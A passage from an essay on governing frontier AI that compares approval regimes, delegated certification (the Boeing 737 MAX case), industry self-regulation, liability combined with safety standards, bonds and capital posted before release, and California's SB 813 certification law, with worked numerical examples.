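The second objection seems the most serious. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can reveal a side effect that affects one in 1,000, because the patients are a fair sample of the people who will take the drug. Giving a model to 3,000 ordinary volunteers would reveal little about what one determined terrorist could do with it. Testers can hire experts to act as the terrorist, but they cannot know how closely the experts resemble a real one.

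*Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, so the fact that software changes does not by itself make approval impossible. A rule could require fresh approval when a developer retrains a model or gives it substantially new abilities, although people would often argue about what counts as substantial.

*Certified Safe* recommends that governments seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but also sets out groundwork they should do first. Carpenter and Ezell similarly hope that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, will reduce the difficulties. A government that demanded approval before good tests existed would have to refuse almost everything or approve models on weak evidence. A requirement to run and report experiments could start earlier, and would produce some of the FDA's benefits while the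 tests improved.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

An approval agency needs people who understand the product, and most of them work for the company that makes it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but the law has long allowed the agency to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who stay on the company's payroll.

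Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process in the 2010s. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about these changes, and left the software out of the training requirements. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia, and the same thing happened in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

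Later investigations found that the FAA had too few people to supervise the work it had delegated. About 45 staff oversaw around 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated duties. Those employees also had conflicting obligations, because reporting a serious fault to the government could delay a project their own manager had promised to finish. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of those who replied to a 2016 internal Boeing survey had perceived potential "undue pressure".

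The FAA was also slow to use its strongest power, grounding the aircraft. After the first 737 MAX crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let airlines keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 80 times the $243.6 million criminal penalty in its 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice. If the FAA had made the threat of grounding credible before the aircraft entered service, Boeing would have had a strong reason to describe MCAS fully.

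This is one case without a comparison group, so it does not prove that delegation always fails. The FAA delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. When Congress reformed the law in 2020, it kept the system but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and prohibited companies from interfering with them. The FAA had taken back the final safety check on each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it began returning part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

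Frontier AI has several of the features that led to delegation in aviation. A few large companies make very complex products and can pay engineers more than a government can. But frontier AI lacks the features that made delegation tolerable, such as decades of accident investigations and detailed engineering standards that outsiders can use to check a company's work. The safety teams that the White House accord requires may be useful to the companies, but a government that treated their findings as its own would repeat the FAA's mistake with fewer ways to check those findings. At the FAA's ratio of one official to 33 company employees, even capable supervisors would mostly read summaries.

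### The chemical industry's code

Companies can also promise to regulate themselves. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association, which had about 180 members, responded in 1989 with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, examines whether it worked.

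Every member had to adopt the programme, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Each firm chose its own goals, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a firm for breaking the codes.

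King and Lenox compared the emissions of members with those of other chemical firms and found that members improved more slowly. Some scholars had expected the program to work without sanctions, because executives might feel ashamed to lag behind their peers, absorb new values from the codes, or learn at the association's meetings how to prevent pollution more cheaply. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because firms can enjoy the better reputation without making the improvements.

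Firms chose whether to join, and dirtier ones may have had more reason to. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, adjusted for this and reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. A code that makes careless firms look careful can protect them from pressure from customers, neighbours and regulators.

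The association later replaced its old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to its reply quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, one of the researchers writes that a government report credited their work with helping the programme to improve. The article adds that successful programmes often use outside checks, and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. The nuclear industry's INPO, which had a strong regulator behind it, fits that description.

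The White House accord is stronger than the original Responsible Care because it calls for outside auditors, but the two are otherwise alike. AI developers also write most of their own standards and share a reputation that one reckless firm could ruin, and nobody has said what happens to a signatory that falls short. The signatories may find it difficult to punish one another. King and Lenox point out that American competition law often limits the penalties an industry can impose on its members. A group of AI companies that shut out a rival would invite a lawsuit.

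King and Lenox could detect the programme's failure only because federal law had required plants both inside and outside the association to publish their toxic emissions since the late 1980s. No law makes AI developers publish comparable figures, so outsiders could not reliably tell if the accord's signatories improved more slowly than other developers.

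## Combining advance commitments with later sanctions

Firms in most established industries face both approaches at once. An American drug company must satisfy the FDA before it sells a medicine, and patients can still sue it afterwards. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987; journal version 1990) observe in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that American law also applies both to hazardous waste, even though economists had usually advised governments to pick whichever was cheaper to administer. Using both is worth the extra cost only if each makes up for a weakness in the other.

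### A minimum standard with liability on top

In Shavell's model of using regulation and liability together, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry. The regulator therefore sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability lets each firm match its precautions to its own risk, but the incentive is too weak because some firms escape lawsuits or cannot pay in full.

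When both are in force, a firm's spending on care is

max(*s*, *x*)

where *s* is the amount the regulator requires and *x* is the amount that the threat of damages makes worthwhile. The regulator can usually set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it anyway.

In Shavell's example, firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires every firm to spend about $86 on care. The table shows how this changes when victims can also sue.

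| Firms' assets | Chance that a victim sues | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Firms the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86 | All |

If firms have assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued, the threat of damages is too weak to make any of them exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing. At the other extreme, if firms could pay for all the harm they did and were always sued for it, liability alone would be best.

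A low official standard may be enough for AI accidents such as a deleted database, because liability works fairly well there. But a legislature should set the standard for AI help with a biological weapon almost as if the courts did not exist.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something firms do not. In an extension of the example, where firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $70 when firms judge the danger correctly. It rises to $81 if the true harm is $10,000 more than firms think, and falls to zero if it is $10,000 less. A government with secret intelligence about terrorists' plans could therefore have good reason to demand tests that a well-meaning developer would consider excessive.

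Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts failing to increase damages to offset the chance that a firm escapes suit, an error they could correct. If they did, and all firms were equally wealthy, using both instruments would never beat using the better one alone. Combining them can help when wealth varies, because the safety standard controls firms too poor to be deterred by a lawsuit while damages deter the rich ones. But Schmitz finds that if the regulator could set a different standard for each level of wealth, it should regulate the poor firms and leave the rich ones to the courts.

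The American state laws on frontier AI do nearly the reverse, since their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This is still defensible because the richest AI developers tend to build the most capable models, whereas Schmitz assumes that a firm's wealth has no effect on the harm it might do. Even the richest developers could not pay for the worst harms, such as a pandemic.

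### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Kolstad and colleagues find a different reason to combine the two, which applies even to firms that can pay in full and never escape a lawsuit. Under a negligence rule, a firm must guess how much care a court will consider reasonable. It chooses its care, *x*, to minimise

*C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) × *A*(*x*)

where *C* is the cost of care, *A* is the expected harm from accidents, and *R* is the probability that a court will find the care inadequate.

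A firm that is fairly sure of the legal standard tends to take too much care, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court. If it is very unsure of the standard, extra care reduces that chance less, and the firm may take too little. It may also take too little if it expects courts to be lenient. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology whose legal standard was highly uncertain, and frontier AI is in a similar position today.

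Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would accept no testing, a 10% chance that it would require $30 million of tests, and a 20% chance that it would require $70 million. The table compares the developer's choices, in millions of dollars.

| Spending on tests | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost, liability only | Developer's expected cost with a $10 million minimum |
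|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 30 | Not allowed |
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 34 | 90 |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 63 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Society would want the developer to spend $30 million on tests, but with liability alone it spends nothing. Suppose a regulator requires at least $10 million of tests, and the developer concludes that no court will accept less. The chance that a court would demand $30 million then rises to one in three, and the chance that it would demand $70 million to two in three. The developer's cheapest choice is now to spend $30 million, three times what the regulator required.

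Kolstad and colleagues prove that the best minimum level of care is generally lower than the ideal level, because a minimum set at the ideal level would push firms beyond it. They also find that regulation makes things worse if firms are already too careful.

Schmitz points out that their model does not explain why liability is necessary, since a regulator that knows $30 million is the right amount could simply require it. But officials may be confident that $10 million is too little without knowing how much would be enough. That is probably true of AI, although the model does not include this uncertainty. The argument also depends on how courts treat the required minimum. If juries accepted meeting it as proof of reasonable care, a developer would spend only $10 million.

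Another reason to combine the two is that money cannot fully compensate victims for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone can work badly in such cases, and that adding a safety rule can help.

### Money that a firm stands to lose

A government can also require a firm to put up money before acting. A *bond* is a deposit, or a guarantor's promise to pay, that the firm forfeits if it breaks a stated condition. With *escrow*, an independent custodian holds the money. Retrospective premiums, by contrast, depend on firms still being able to pay after a disaster.

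Texas has tried something similar with oil and gas producers. A small driller could pollute the land and avoid paying for the damage by declaring bankruptcy. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a 2001 law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based each premium on the driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

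Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the requirement's effects using state records and differences in how it affected firms. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and they produced less. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of that production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

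This is good evidence that financial requirements can change who does dangerous work as well as how carefully they do it. In Texas, the change favoured firms with better records. The same might not happen in AI, because nobody has shown that the largest developers are the safest, and a costly bond could exclude a careful newcomer.

Bonds can also be far too small to pay for the damage. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that the state collects bonds before companies start operating and bases the amount on how many wells they have. A campaigner told the magazine that taxpayers would still have to pay to plug abandoned wells. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined large oil and gas bankruptcies between 2018 and 2020. The companies had estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion but had bought $281 million in bonds, less than a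 fifth of that amount. Another estimate put the possible clean-up cost at $10.3 billion.

An AI bond would need a condition that is as easy to check as whether a company has plugged a well. A ban on releasing the model without a certificate would be much easier to enforce than a requirement that the model be safe. The safety requirement would not work because experts could argue for years about whether the developer had met it.

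### Capital posted before release

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this idea to a race to build AGI. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, explains why the threat of a catastrophe may not slow such a race at all. Suppose that two rivals could each release an AGI system first. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, *V* the value of winning, *I* the cost of releasing it, and *D* each side's loss if it is unsafe. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect:

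Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the loss is the same on both lines and doesn't affect which position is better. Being first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, costs $8 billion to release, and would cost each side $100 billion if it were unsafe. If winning is worth $20 billion, the leader expects to lose $12 billion and the follower $20 billion. Because leading loses less than following, each side rushes to release a system that it expects to lose money on. They will race for any prize above $10 billion, although a planner who counted both sides' losses would release the system only if the prize were worth at least $60 billion.

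Nobody would be alive to collect a penalty for causing human extinction, so Tan wants each developer to post capital in advance and forfeit it if it releases a system without an independent safety certificate, even if the system causes no harm. Tan argues that this requirement would reduce the risk of both extinction and survivable accidents, because the same flaws could cause either.

If *K* is the capital posted, Tan's equation for the smallest prize worth racing for is

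*V** = [*I* + (1 − π)*K*] / π

In words, the prize, discounted by the chance that the system is unsafe and there is no prize, must cover the cost of release plus the expected loss of the capital. To make developers wait as long as the planner would, *K* must equal 2*D*, which is $200 billion in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller amounts would still help. With $20 billion posted, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from $10 billion to $15 billion.

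The equation does not quite match the proposal. It takes the capital only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas Tan wants the developer to forfeit it for any uncertified release. If the loss is certain, the smallest prize becomes

*V** = (*I* + *K*) / π

and $40 billion is enough to match the planner's choice, a fifth of Tan's figure. A developer could also get the certificate and recover its money. If certificates were reliable, the capital would only have to exceed what the developer could gain by releasing the system without one. That makes the idea far more practical than a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin.

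Tan acknowledges that a developer might still gladly forfeit its capital to win total strategic dominance, and therefore also proposes sharing the prize. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from $10 billion to $20 billion, even with no capital at stake. Tan's model treats the rivals as countries, but the proposal is much better suited to companies under the same government.

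### Should a certificate protect a developer in court?

Shavell notes that complying with regulations generally does not protect a firm from liability. A developer that has paid for a review and passed it may feel that it should not also face a lawsuit, but Shavell's model supports the rule. If compliance gave full immunity, no firm would spend more on safety than the standard required. In his example, where firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the regulator would then have to raise its standard from $70 to $86. The safest firms would spend too much and the most dangerous would spend too little.

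Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would nevertheless encourage developers to join a voluntary scheme by protecting them from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, provided they met a heightened standard of care. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball thinks a central government regulator would probably adapt too slowly.

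Immunity would matter most for harms whose damages developers can afford to pay, such as fraud. Suppose a better fraud filter costs $40 million and, without immunity, would reduce a certified developer's expected damages by $100 million. With immunity, the filter would save the developer nothing in damages, so it would have little reason to buy the filter unless its certifier required it.

A *rebuttable presumption* is a weaker protection, under which the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. If this halved plaintiffs' chances of winning, the filter would still save the developer $50 million, so the developer would buy it.

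California considered both kinds of protection in SB 813. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as providing "civil immunity" for harms caused by certified models. Another early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a rebuttable presumption instead.

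The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), but the official summary of the final law mentions neither protection. The law requires a state agency to take steps by January 2028 to select and regulate independent organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits it covers.

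Without legal protection, developers have less reason to seek a voluntary certificate, though some may want one to reassure customers or insurers. OpenAI supported both laws in their final form. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would have separate rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Protection from lawsuits would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to its clients. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants they inspected often reported false readings, and a certificate that saved a developer hundreds of millions of dollars in damages would create a stronger temptation. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but one is hard to avoid when certifiers compete. If a government has to offer developers something, a legal presumption in their favor, which they would lose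 by hiding test results, seems better than immunity.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose a large developer expects to earn $2 billion from a new model, and the law combines fees, a bond, fines and liability. All figures here are invented.

Ten developers each pay a $1.5 million annual fee in advance. The fees fund 50 specialist reviewers, who are already at work when a developer submits its model.

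The developer then deposits $500 million with a custodian and forfeits the money if it releases the model without a certificate. Skipping the review would save $50 million by avoiding a ten-day delay and another $40 million on a biological-weapons test. Beating a rival to market might be worth a further $300 million. The total gain of $390 million is less than the deposit, so the developer waits for the certificate.

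A $500 million fine would have much the same effect on a company this rich. The bond's main advantage is that the government does not have to collect the money after a long court case, which matters more for a developer that might go bankrupt.

During the review, the developer could run a cheap version of the $40 million test and report it as the full one. The reviewers have a 50% chance of noticing, so the fine must exceed $80 million to deter this, and the legislature sets it at $100 million. If there were no reviewers and the chance of discovery were only 10%, the fine would have to exceed $400 million.

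After the release, the developer learns that criminals are using the model for fraud in a way the reviewers did not foresee. Monitoring suspicious accounts would cost $30 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. No rule requires the monitoring, but the developer will do it if it expects to pay for more than 60% of the harm, an incentive that immunity would remove.

| Part | What it adds | What it costs a developer that complies |
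|---|---|---|
| Fee | Reviewers who can recognise a weak test | $1.5 million a year |
| Review | A chance to stop a dangerous model | $50 million in delay and $40 million for the test |
| Bond | A reason to wait for the certificate | About $10 million to finance the deposit for 90 days at 8% a year |
| Fine | A reason to run the test properly | Nothing, unless reviewers accuse it wrongly |
| Residual liability | A reason to take precautions that the rules missed | $30 million for monitoring, plus any damages and legal fees |

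The developer spends about $100 million before release, or 5% of what it expects to earn. Most of this is for the delay and the test, and very little is for the reviewers. Doubling the number of reviewers would cost each developer another $1.5 million a year, and would be worthwhile if it shortened a single review by a few hours.

The combined scheme is weakest when reviewers mistakenly approve a dangerous model. The developer then gets its deposit back and pays no fine, so only liability remains, and that is too weak for a catastrophe. Protection against the largest risks therefore depends mostly on how good the review is.

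Penalties can also add up to more than the legislature intended. A developer that faked a test might have to pay a fine, forfeit its deposit and compensate victims for the same violation. The law could count the forfeited deposit towards the fine. Damages should stay separate because they compensate the victims.

A start-up could not raise a fixed $500 million deposit, so requiring one would force it to leave the market or join a larger company. But the start-up might gain only $45 million by avoiding the review, so a $60 million deposit would be enough to make it wait. The legislature can safely scale the deposit to that gain, but it cannot relax the biological-weapons test in the same way, because a start-up's model might help a terrorist as much as a large company's would.
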